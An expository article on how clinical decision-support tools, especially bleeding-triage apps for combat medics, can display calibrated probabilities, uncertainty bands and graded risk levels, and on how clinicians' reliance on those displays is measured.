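# Displaying algorithm confidence and uncertainty to clinicians making time-critical decisions

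## What the algorithm tells the medic and how reliance is measured

Clinical decision-support software uses a patient's measurements to produce an estimate that is meant to help a clinician decide what to do. In trauma care, the estimate often concerns bleeding. Uncontrolled blood loss, or haemorrhage, is the leading cause of preventable death among combat casualties, and Lagasse (2024), in *Vital Signs*, gives the median survival time as two to three hours. Designers disagree about what to show the clinician on screen and how to convey the estimate's uncertainty.

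A medic might have four casualties after an explosion. One has a mangled leg with a tourniquet already on it, one is shouting, and two lie quietly with no large wound in view. A vital-signs monitor sends heart rate and blood pressure to the medic's phone, which after a few minutes rates one of the two quiet men at high risk of bleeding. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared such an app, APPRAISE-HRI, in April 2024. It rates the risk within ten minutes, according to *FDA clears first AI software for hemorrhage triage of combat casualties* (Lagasse, 2024). The U.S. Army's *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* describes a trial of other portable trauma sensors during Sword 2026, an exercise in Poland.

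### What the rating feeds, and what errors cost

The rating affects whom the medic treats first, who leaves on the next vehicle or aircraft, and who gets blood. It can mislead her into giving a badly hurt casualty too low a priority (undertriage) or a lightly hurt casualty too high a priority (overtriage). An undertriaged casualty waits for care he needs at once and may die as a result. An overtriaged casualty takes up staff, transport and supplies that someone else needs.

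Both errors are common, but their rates vary widely. *Factors affecting the accuracy of prehospital triage application and prehospital scene time* scored first responders in simulated mass-casualty exercises against prepared patient profiles and found 12.6% overtriage and 3.7% undertriage. Rates are higher in working trauma systems. *Artificial intelligence in emergency trauma perioperative management*, a review, puts undertriage at 10–35% of patients who need a major trauma centre and overtriage at 25–50% in many systems.

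Civilian services tend to consider overtriage less harmful than undertriage. The German study *Trauma team activation following motor vehicle accidents* cites data from Tignanelli and colleagues showing a death rate of 30% among patients who met a criterion for a full trauma team but did not get one, compared with 21% among correctly triaged patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and the German study found no deaths among its own few undertriaged patients, so it is uncertain how much undertriage increases the risk of death.

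Overtriage does more harm when evacuation is limited, because a casualty who is not bleeding may take the only seat available that day. Stassis (2026), in *How US Army combat medics are preparing for an Indo-Pacific fight*, lists distance, contested airspace and limited evacuation platforms among the factors that could delay care. Officials quoted by DefenseScoop (2026) call the "golden hour", the old aim of controlling a casualty's bleeding within an hour of injury, a "foregone luxury" in large-scale combat.

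The same problem is more acute with blood transfusion. *Reducing blood wastage through introduction of a transfusion team* describes patient history, examination and vital signs as "all poorly specific for critical bleeding", and notes that avoidable transfusions are common. When casualties outnumber units of blood, the *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* gives priority to patients whose haemorrhage is survivable, whose bleeding a team can control within a realistic time, and who would benefit from transfusion in the meantime. Bleeding risk is therefore only part of the decision, and a casualty who is almost certainly bleeding may still be a poor candidate for the last unit.

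The medic has to combine the rating with information the phone doesn't have. Lagasse reports that the FDA cleared the app on the same basis, to give "situational awareness" and not to "diagnose or direct treatment". How much weight she should give the rating depends on exactly what it means.

### Risk, uncertainty and confidence

Displays often fail to distinguish three quantities. The first is the patient's risk, or how likely this casualty is to have the condition. The algorithm estimates it as a risk score, such as a 40% chance of major bleeding. The second is the uncertainty about that risk, or how far off the 40% might be, which designers can show as a confidence band, say from 30% to 50%. The third is the clinician's own confidence, or how sure the medic feels of her judgement. She may be confident even when the score is 50%, because she has seen the wound.

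The word "confidence" on a screen adds to the confusion, because software can also display a confidence score, which estimates how likely its own output is to be correct. Suppose an algorithm turns its risk score into a yes-or-no answer. A casualty with a 20% risk of bleeding gets the answer "not bleeding", which has an 80% chance of being right if the risk score is sound. A hurried reader could mistake the 80% for the casualty's risk of bleeding, which is actually 20%.

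The uncertainty of a risk estimate matters separately from the risk itself. Suppose two casualties both have a risk score of 50%, but the uncertainty band runs from 45% to 55% for the first and from 10% to 90% for the second. The first casualty's risk is well established, so going over the same vital signs again will not help, and the medic should weigh a missed bleed against a wasted seat and act. The second may be fairly safe or very probably bleeding. A minute spent checking the blood-pressure cuff, looking under the body armour or taking new readings could change his estimate substantially.

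Some tools already show an interval around their risk estimates. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show the output of CRASH, a calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, for a hypothetical 54-year-old man. His estimated risk of death or severe disability at six months is 59%, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. Every value in that interval counts as high risk. Riley and colleagues argue that if the interval had run from 8.1% to 89.1%, one might doubt whether the model was informative enough to guide a decision about him.

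Whether a band matters depends on where the decision threshold falls as well as on the band's width. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* uses the example of statins, which doctors typically prescribe above a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. An interval from 30% to 95% is very wide but may be harmless, because doctors would prescribe statins at either end. An interval from 5% to 30% is narrower but contains the threshold. If our medic would evacuate anyone whose risk exceeds 30%, she would evacuate the man with the band from 45% to 55%, but the other man's band leaves the decision open.

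If the medic must choose immediately, showing her the uncertainty doesn't change her decision, because her best estimate is 50% for both men and she would take the same action for each. Riley and colleagues accept this objection, but quote a distinction between the decision to make now and how confident to be in it, which helps determine whether to look for more information. An uncertainty band is therefore most useful on a screen when the medic can still seek that information. They add that accounting for uncertainty can also change the best estimate itself. In their example, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 5% or more. The model's fixed equation gives him a risk of 5.1%, but averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 4.7%, which changes the advice to no biopsy. Software can make that correction without displaying a band.

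The algorithm's uncertainty comes from two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible chance. Two casualties with identical readings can have different outcomes, and no algorithm working only from those readings could tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. The algorithm may have been trained on too few patients, or on patients and equipment unlike the current ones, and in those cases a better model or a better-informed human would do better. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviews work on body-sensor signals such as heart and brain tracings. It classes a disconnected lead as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because the signal is missing from the recording, and a new patient group or sensor type as a source of epistemic uncertainty.

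In principle, uncertainty due to chance calls for another recording or another test, since a second expert looking at the same trace would have no more information. If the uncertainty is due to ignorance, a clinician's reading of that trace may help. But de Jong and colleagues explain that current methods cannot reliably separate the two in classification tasks, because estimates of one tend to rise and fall with estimates of the other. These methods therefore cannot reliably support a screen that prompts "measure again" for the first kind of uncertainty and "use your own judgement" for the second.

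What counts as chance also depends on the algorithm's inputs. An app that receives only heart rate and blood pressure must treat as chance everything those measurements don't capture, including some things the medic can plainly see. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of reference classes. A risk score is the frequency of an event among people who share certain measured features. If different features are used, the same person belongs to a different group, with a different risk.

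Calibration is the agreement between an algorithm's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases that a well-calibrated algorithm scores at 70%, about 70 in 100 turn out positive. If only 40 do, the scores are too high and anyone who takes them at face value will overreact. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, treats calibration as the foundation of a model's reliability and warns that clinicians may underuse or over-rely on a tool that hasn't been tested on outside data.

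Calibration is measured across a group, though, so a well-calibrated model can still give an unreliable estimate for the one patient the medic is treating. Barreñada and colleagues measured how much a patient's estimate varies from model to model. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant and ran all of them on the same 100 patients. The models differed in training sample, modelling choices, measurement method and the hospital that supplied the data. When only the sample varied, the range containing 95% of a patient's estimates averaged 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the other choices varied too, the range averaged 39 points even with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient it was 99. Calibration and the ability to separate malignant from benign tumours barely changed across these comparisons.

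The exact numbers will not carry over to bleeding, because the larger training sets were synthetic and ovarian surgery differs greatly from roadside care. In both settings, though, the usual confidence band reflects only sampling error, the part of the uncertainty that more data can reduce. A display that reads "50%, give or take 5" may therefore show only the smallest part of the uncertainty.

A bedside number can likewise be accurate on average but far off in a single reading. *Experimental evaluation of a real-time implementation of compensatory reserve measurement* tested software that uses a fingertip sensor to estimate how much capacity the body has left to compensate for lost blood. In 20 volunteers under simulated blood loss, the median error was −0.95%, but the median absolute error, in which overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, was 19%.

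### Following and rejecting the output

Reliance means acting on the algorithm's output, as observed in the medic's decisions. When the output is a plain yes or no, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Correct decision |

Appropriate reliance is a pattern, across many cases, of following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This matches the traditional scheme in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), which also points to a finer one that accounts for what the person thought before the advice arrived. If a medic has already decided that a man is bleeding and the phone then gives the same answer, the medic has "followed" a right output that did not change the decision. Measures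 such as relative AI reliance therefore count how often people who started out wrong switched after receiving correct advice.

To measure how much an algorithm's advice changes a medic's judgement, researchers need a record of the medic's judgement before the advice. *The impact of the Trauma Triage App on pre-hospital trauma triage*, a trial protocol, describes one way to collect this during real ambulance work. The ambulance professional enters a judgement in the app, then completes a short questionnaire. The app calculates the probability of severe injury and advises for or against a higher-level trauma centre, after which the professional enters a judgement again.

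The before-and-after record also helps identify automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output too much weight and look less hard at other evidence. Automation bias is one explanation of overreliance, but the two are easy to confuse. If the phone wrongly rates a bleeding man as low risk and the medic passes him over, the rating may have stopped her from examining his abdomen. Or she may have examined him, found nothing and reached the same wrong view unaided. We can distinguish these cases only by using her earlier judgement or a comparison group that worked without the phone. Clinicians can also rely on a tool too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found reports of clinicians who accepted incorrect recommendations, and of clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even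 where the tool was performing within its expected bounds.

Many researchers ask clinicians whether they trust the tool, which is easier than measuring reliance but captures a reported attitude. Of the 57 studies in that review that measured trust explicitly, 41 used self-reports and 17 observed behaviour such as overriding the output, with some studies doing both. Only 6 used a measure that tied trust to whether the tool was right. Strong and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not permit a robust estimate of how far stated trust and observed reliance diverge, or in which direction. They also conclude that a rise in reported trust is not evidence of well-calibrated reliance, and similarly that clinicians' own confidence can stay the same while their behaviour changes.

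What a study means by "reliance" also needs checking. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an industrial study of a dashboard and a chat interface, measured "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to use the system for later decisions. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether a medic follows the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. She may sincerely say that she would rely on an app and then override it on the next casualty, or call it useless and still hesitate when it flashes red.

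### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Clinicians' decisions are better evidence of reliance than their attitudes, but a study can still count decisions in a way that hides what matters. Suppose an algorithm gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 75 of 100 cases. Clinicians follow 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the correct decision. The clinicians are therefore correct in 65 cases, 52.5 by following a right answer and 12.5 by rejecting a wrong one.

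Adding a cue to the screen, such as a confidence score, might lead clinicians to follow all outputs more often, so that the rates at which they follow right and wrong outputs both rise by 10 points. They would gain 7.5 correct decisions among the right outputs and lose 2.5 among the wrong ones, ending at 70 correct out of 100. They would also now follow 60% of the wrong outputs. Their decisions would improve overall, but they would be no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates would still be 20 points.

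A better cue would raise the first rate by 10 points and lower the second by 10. That would give 75 correct decisions and double the gap to 40 points.

| Clinicians' behaviour | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs followed | Correct, algorithm right in 75 | Correct, algorithm right in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 50% | 65 | 60 |
| Cue raises both rates | 80% | 60% | 70 | 60 |
| Cue raises the first and lowers the second | 80% | 40% | 75 | 70 |
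| Clinicians follow every output | 100% | 100% | 75 | 50 |

As the last column shows, the cue that raises both rates helps only when the algorithm is right more often than wrong. With an algorithm that is right in only 50 cases, the extra following adds 5 correct decisions and removes 5, so the total stays at 60. With one that is right in 40 cases, the total would fall by 2. A tool that did well in a hospital trial may do worse on other patients with other sensors. In the bottom row, clinicians who follow the better algorithm every time score 75, the same as those who learned to catch 60% of its errors. If an experiment's report gave only the total, readers could not tell the two groups apart.

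*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes the same distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell which recommendations to follow. Overall accuracy combines the two losses, yet it was the main measure in 39 of the 73 diagnostic studies with quantifiable outcomes that Strong and colleagues counted. Testing whether a cue helps people spot errors requires measuring how often they followed the right outputs and, separately, how often they followed the wrong ones.

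That test can be applied to four rival views of what the screen should show. The first is that the medic should see a calibrated probability, so that she can weigh the risk against the consequences of each error. The second is that she should see a few coloured risk levels, because a person under pressure can act on a category faster than on a percentage. The third is that she should see the reasons behind the output, such as the vital signs that drove it, so that she can check them against the casualty in front of her. The fourth is that the algorithm should hide any output it rates as unreliable and show that it has abstained, leaving her to decide without it.

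## The case for showing a calibrated probability

People who favour displaying a probability argue that risk labels discard information. When software labels casualties "high risk" or "low risk", everyone with the same label looks alike, and two men with risks of 29% and 31% get different labels if the cut-off is 30%. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the example of a woman with a 30% risk of cancer who is labelled "low-risk" because she falls below the cut-off. A doctor who saw the 30% might manage her differently.

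A medic can also combine a number with her own findings. Suppose the phone shows a 20% risk of bleeding for one of the two quiet men. Of 100 casualties with that score, 20 are bleeding. Suppose 12 of those 20 have a tense abdomen, as do 12 of the 80 who are not bleeding. If she finds that his abdomen is tense, he belongs with those 24 casualties, half of whom are bleeding, so his risk is now 50%. She could not work this out from "moderate risk". Few medics will do this calculation at the roadside, but a rough version of it ("one in five, and now his belly is hard") is ordinary clinical reasoning.

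This calculation works only if the finding adds information the algorithm hasn't already used. If the phone already has the heart rate, a medic who raises her estimate because she feels a fast pulse at the wrist counts the same evidence twice. British guidance on heart disease similarly combines scores with judgement. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* reports that the guideline body NICE stresses that risk scores are approximate for any one patient and that clinicians should interpret them alongside informed clinical judgement.

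### Who sets the threshold for acting

The central argument for a number concerns who decides when a risk is high enough to act on. Let p be a casualty's risk of major bleeding. If the medic evacuates him and he is not bleeding, the harm is C_fp, the cost of a false positive: a wasted seat, and whatever happens to the man who could have had it. If she keeps him and he is bleeding, the harm is C_fn, the cost of a false negative. Evacuating him therefore carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × C_fp, and keeping him carries an expected harm of p × C_fn. Evacuation is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which happens when

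p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as a needless evacuation, the threshold for evacuating is a bleeding probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The medic should evacuate a man with a 15% chance of bleeding, even though he is probably not bleeding.

Suppose that two of the unit's three vehicles break down, and a needless evacuation does three times as much harm as before. The threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%, so the man at 15% stays, though his own risk is unchanged. A label that the manufacturer fixed at 10% would still mark him "high risk". Wynants and colleagues make the same point about health systems with long waiting lists, where a needless referral delays treatment for someone who needs it.

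C_fn should count only the harm that acting would have prevented. Wynants and colleagues apply this to ADNEX, an algorithm that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They estimate that 95 of 100 women with a missed cancer die or suffer severe illness, compared with 15 of 100 whose cancer is found and treated, so C_fn is the difference, 80. They set the harm of needless surgery at 5, which gives a threshold of 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The same correction applies to the medic. If the journey takes so long that many bleeding casualties die on the way, evacuation prevents less harm, and the threshold rises again.

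Software developers often skip this reasoning and pick the threshold that classifies the most patients correctly in their data. This treats the two errors as equally bad, and in the ADNEX data it gives a threshold of 31% instead of 6%. Among 1,000 women like those in the data, about 410 of whom would have cancer, moving from 6% to 31% would spare about 140 women a needless intervention but miss about 41 more cancers. The 6% threshold assumes that missing one cancer is as bad as 16 needless interventions, so missing 41 would be as bad as about 650 needless interventions, far more than the 140 avoided.

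Wynants and colleagues accept that reliable data on these harms are rare. They suggest asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true case. An answer of sixteen gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 16), again about 6%, and a medical officer who would accept nine wasted seats to get one bleeding casualty out has chosen 10%. Wynants and colleagues also recommend testing a model at a range of plausible thresholds. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a similar approach in a hospital programme, whose developers give the clinical team a table with the number of alerts, the share of true cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct at several thresholds, and the team chooses one.

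That practice weakens the argument for putting the number on the medic's own screen. If a medical officer can set the threshold before a mission and change it when vehicles break down, the software can update its labels to match, and the medic doesn't need to see a percentage. The number could still help her in two cases. She may know something that no advance setting allowed for, such as that a truck has just become free. Or three casualties may be over the threshold when only one seat is left. Their labels would be the same, so only the scores could separate them, although the scores rank casualties by risk and not by who would benefit most from evacuation.

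### Making the number honest

The threshold formula assumes that the scores are well calibrated. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Calibration* (2019), Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year heart-disease risk, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on data from 2 million patients. The models were almost equally good at ranking people who developed the disease above those who did not. But Framingham's scores were too high, so at a 20% threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selected 110.

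Developers can see the fault in a reliability diagram. They sort past patients into groups, or "bins", by score, then plot each bin's average score against the share of its patients who had the condition. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Here is an invented example with 200 casualties in three bins.

| Bin | Casualties | Average score | Actually bleeding | Gap |
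|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 100 | 10% | 12 (12%) | 2 points |
| Middle scores | 60 | 40% | 18 (30%) | 10 points |
| High scores | 40 | 80% | 24 (60%) | 20 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure, the average gap weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of patients in bin b, N is the total number of patients, f_b is the share of patients in the bin with the condition and p_b is the bin's average score. For these casualties, the ECE is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20, or 8 percentage points. The same formula works for a confidence score if f_b is the share of the algorithm's answers in the bin that were right.

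An ECE of 8 points doesn't show that the largest gap is among the highest scores, or that the model overstates risk there and slightly understates it among the lowest. A gap also matters only if it puts a casualty on the wrong side of the evacuation threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the error in the middle bin changes nothing, because 40% and 30% both mean "evacuate". With a threshold of 35%, 60 casualties would be evacuated even though their true rate of bleeding is below the threshold. A model that gave all 200 casualties a score of 27%, the overall rate of bleeding, would have an ECE of zero but be useless for choosing among them. Kelly adds that many measures used as evidence of reliability have no accepted cut-off, and that what counts as tolerable depends on the setting.

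Calibration also takes more data than many developers of trauma tools have. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without it. The invented example has only 54 who are bleeding. Many developers don't check calibration at all. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, systematic appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

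Developers can often repair a badly calibrated model after training. The simplest repair shifts every score up or down until the average matches the observed rate. A second adjustment squeezes the scores together when high scores are too high and low scores too low, or spreads them apart in the opposite case. Isotonic recalibration is more flexible. It replaces each score with the frequency observed among similar scores, while ensuring that a higher score never maps to a lower risk. Developers with enough local patients can also re-estimate the model itself. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres. Its risk estimates were too high and too extreme for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, and re-estimating its coefficients on those patients improved the match between predicted and observed risk.

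Recalibration does not always succeed. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children* reports a model that separated the two groups of children very well but whose highest scores were still too extreme after isotonic recalibration. The paper attributes this to class-weighted training, which makes errors on one outcome count more. Developers of bleeding models will be tempted to use the same weighting, because bleeding is rare in most trauma data. Even successful recalibration holds only for patients like those in the data used for it, so calibration may be lost when a tool moves to a new setting.

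### Showing how far off the number might be

Some advocates of showing a probability would add a confidence band. To draw one, developers need a set of slightly different estimates for the same patient. With a simple statistical model, they can bootstrap, which means resampling the training patients at random many times, refitting the model each time and recording the spread of the estimates. With neural networks, they can train several separately, as an ensemble. If five networks give probabilities of 30%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% for a casualty, the screen might show 40% with a bar from 30% to 50%.

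Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. The software runs one network repeatedly, each time with a different random part switched off. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images, and found that this was the most common method. It also found that researchers had rarely used the resulting estimates to build clinicians' or patients' trust. An exception is the tool in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025). For each patient at a Danish online clinic, the software ran its network 100 times with 5% of it switched off, then drew the results as a violin plot, a shape that is widest where the estimates cluster.

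These bands still leave out much of the uncertainty, because ten networks trained on one hospital's patients may give similar predictions for a soldier who has been marching in the heat and all be wrong. Riley and colleagues suggest comparing a band with the decision threshold by calculating how much of the spread falls on each side. For one casualty, 60% might fall below the evacuation threshold and 40% above it, which is close enough to justify another blood-pressure reading.

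Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible answers. Developers measure how badly the model's output fitted the truth in calibration cases with known answers, then find the cut-off that 95% of those cases stay within. For a new casualty, the software lists every answer that stays within the cut-off. If the only possible answers are "bleeding" and "not bleeding", the screen shows one of them when the other falls outside the cut-off, and both when neither does. de Jong and colleagues think clinicians may find such sets easier to interpret, especially when there are many possible answers, as with heart rhythm disorders. When there are only two, a set containing both shows only that the model is uncertain.

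The method is attractive because it guarantees coverage, meaning that the set will contain the true answer at least 95% of the time, provided the new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. A poor model meets this guarantee by routinely listing many answers. But the 95% is an average over all patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 casualties are bleeding. If the set contains the true answer for all 900 who are not bleeding but for only 50 of the 100 who are, coverage is exactly 95%, even though the tool has ruled out bleeding in half of the patients who have it.

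The medic could also misread a set that lists only one answer. Suppose 400 of those 1,000 sets listed both possibilities. Those sets cannot be wrong, so all 50 errors fall among the 600 casualties who got one answer, and their error rate is about 8%, not 5%. Developers can set separate cut-offs for bleeding and non-bleeding cases so that the sets include the right answer 95% of the time in each group, but this usually means that more sets list both. Even then, the figure describes a group rather than the individual casualty. A fixed 95% also means that the developer has chosen the error rate in advance, so the medic can't weigh the two errors for herself, which is what advocates of showing a probability most want her to be able to do.

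### Percentages, counts, graphs and words

The same risk can be shown as "70%", as a natural frequency such as "7 of 10 patients like this", as a graph, or as the word "likely". Many advocates of probability prefer the natural frequency because it is harder to misread. A medic can mistake "70%" for the severity of the bleeding, the share of blood lost or the reliability of the phone. "7 of 10 patients like this are bleeding" makes clear what the number refers to, and it reminds the medic that the score describes a group of similar patients. Riley and colleagues, for example, describe a 30% risk of death within five years as 30 expected deaths in a group of 100 people with the patient's characteristics.

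A count can still look more exact than it is. In an example from *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer*, an 11% risk of heart disease means that 11 of 100 similar people would develop it, but the count might be 10 or 12 in another such group. Chance alone would produce a wider range than that, from about 5 to 17 in most groups of 100.

Counts also make evidence easier to combine. In the tense abdomen example, finding the probability of bleeding took only counting, since 12 of the 24 casualties with the sign were bleeding. Starting from "20%", "60%" and "15%", the medic would need Bayes' theorem to reach the same answer. But this advantage depends on showing the whole tree of counts, and a phone that displays only "2 of 10" shows just the first branch.

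The denominator matters too. On a scale of 10, scores of 6% and 14% both round to "1 of 10", even though an evacuation threshold of 10% would lead to opposite decisions for them. A scale of 100 avoids this problem but takes longer to picture. Mixing scales is worse, since a hurried reader may see "3 of 20" and "8 of 100" and compare only the 3 and the 8.

A graph can show both the count and the band, for instance as a row of ten figures with seven filled in, or as a marker on a line with the threshold drawn across it. Words are the quickest to read but, on this view, the hardest to defend. Medics differ on what "likely" means, and a unit can't check afterwards whether its "likely" casualties were bleeding as often as they should have been.

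### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians tend to say they want to see uncertainty. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, surveyed 23 health professionals who looked after cancer patients with COVID-19. Of these, 22 at least slightly agreed that they wanted to know a model's uncertainty, including 10 who strongly agreed, the highest share of "strongly agree" answers in the study. Other information was almost as popular, with 21 considering an explanation of the individual recommendation important. The tool they then tried displayed no uncertainty, so they were describing what they expected to want.

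The five psychologists whom Kelly and colleagues interviewed did use such a display. They read the violin plots correctly, although they kept mixing up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty" after the interviewer had defined both. One looked for "this big round shape" and where it sat on the scale, and another worried about shapes that overlapped. They also thought the tool should display a notice of when to trust its output and when not to, and that this should be added before the clinic put the tool into use. So they could interpret the full distribution but still wanted the software to show what to conclude from it.

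Intensive-care staff also gave mixed answers. Of the 14 Australian doctors and nurses in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), by Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, six wanted the display to show the AI's certainty or possible bias, and one of them asked for "shades of confidence". Five wanted information they could read at a glance, and three wanted colour coding. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* found that the specialists who run heart-lung machines preferred a decision tree to a probability chart for explaining the software's advice. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that participants wanted uncluttered information suited to the task, and had no fixed preference for more or less of it.

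These groups were all small, and they stated their preferences in interviews and questionnaires, not while making a time-critical decision such as choosing among four casualties with a vehicle waiting.

### Whether people can use a probability

One objection is that people misread probabilities. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that clinicians often struggle to interpret displays of uncertainty and may ignore them when making decisions. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics*, warn that when the information is too complex, clinicians may simply treat the output as correct or incorrect. A medic shown "40%, range 30–50%" may likewise read it as "probably not bleeding" and leave a man behind, even if the threshold for evacuation is below 40% and she should have evacuated him. Riley and colleagues, who want model developers to quantify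 uncertainty, don't recommend presenting it to patients by default, because even a single risk is hard for some people to understand.

Defenders reply that much of this is a fault of presentation. Naming the condition and using a count answers the question "40% of what?", and drawing the threshold beside the score shows that 40% can be a reason to act. İlgen and colleagues propose layers, with a short summary built around the decision and more detail on request. On the phone, that could mean "40 of 100 like him are bleeding" next to the evacuation line, with the band one tap away. Training can also help. An instructor can give medics scored cases and then tell them the outcomes, so they learn what a 40% casualty is like.

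A clearer format can help a clinician who misreads a probability, but it may do little for one who has no attention to spare for it. There is little direct evidence either way. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found only two studies that tested showing clinicians how certain the software was, and their results were mixed. Wynants and colleagues themselves make an exception for emergencies, accepting that risk groups tied to a recommended action make decisions easier when staff must triage quickly and have little room to deliberate.

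## The case for a few coloured risk levels

People who would show the medic a few risk levels instead of a percentage start from that exception for emergencies. Under fire, she may have a second to look at the phone between packing one man's wound and crawling to the next. She can read "high" in that time, and she can practise one action for each level until it takes no thought. If the phone shows 43%, she has to stop and work out what to do, and she would do the same thing at 41%. According to Service to America Medals' *Jaques Reifman and the APPRAISE Team*, the designers of the Army's bleeding software had to plan for medics who might be "tired, distracted, inexperienced or overwhelmed".

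Her decision is also a choice between categories. She puts a man on the vehicle or leaves him, and when she radios for evacuation she has to give him a precedence such as urgent or routine. She therefore has to convert any percentage into a category, and advocates of levels want senior clinicians to do this before the mission. A level also implies less precision than a percentage, which suits estimates that, like those for the ovarian tumours, may shift by tens of percentage points depending on the developers' choices.

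### From yes-or-no alarms to graded ones

The idea comes from research on alarms in cockpits and control rooms. A conventional alarm either sounds or stays silent. Designers set it to sound on weak evidence to avoid missing a real emergency, so many of its alarms are false. Operators then respond late or stop responding, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect.

Yes-or-no bleeding alerts also don't show an ambulance crew whether a patient has barely crossed the threshold or is far beyond it. *Development and validation of a pre-hospital "Red Flag" alert* reports a test of one such alert on 2,999 patients. It caught 70% of severe haemorrhages, but only 36% of the patients it flagged had one.

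In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm, which shows how probable the emergency is. Their participants did a tracking task while checking a row of four numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitor indicated how likely the signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. Only four people took part, so the experiment showed little more than that the idea was worth pursuing.

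A later experiment shows more clearly how people use graded alerts. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtractions to order chemicals while deciding whether to repair each of 100 containers that an automatic checker had inspected. About 30 containers were faulty. The checker was equally accurate for everyone and raised 68 alerts. One group saw every alert in red, while the others saw alerts graded by how likely they were to be right.

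| Display | Alert | Share of alerts that were right | Alerts shown | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Students with the three-stage display made fewer wrong decisions than those with the yes-or-no alarm, and students with the four-stage display made fewer still. The three-stage display also helped students tell true alerts from false ones. The yes-or-no display gave no way to do this, so its users would have followed both kinds at about the same rate, 56%. The figures for the three-stage display imply that its users followed about 60% of the true alerts and only 27% of the false ones.

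Nearly all of that gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the number of faulty containers missed, which is the error equivalent to the medic leaving a bleeding man behind. The yellow alerts explain this result. About 15 of the 52 yellow alerts in the three-stage group were true. Students acted on 12 of them with nothing to guide their choice, so on average they would have caught three or four of the 15 true ones.

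The extra stages may not have caused the improvement. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, repeated the comparison with 60 students and added a yes-or-no alarm with a stricter threshold, so that 69% of its alerts were right. Students with this alarm missed fewer faulty containers than any other group, even though the alarm flagged fewer of them. They trusted it enough to act whenever it sounded. Of the 14 students with a four-stage display, 10 ignored most of the lowest alerts, treating yellow like green.

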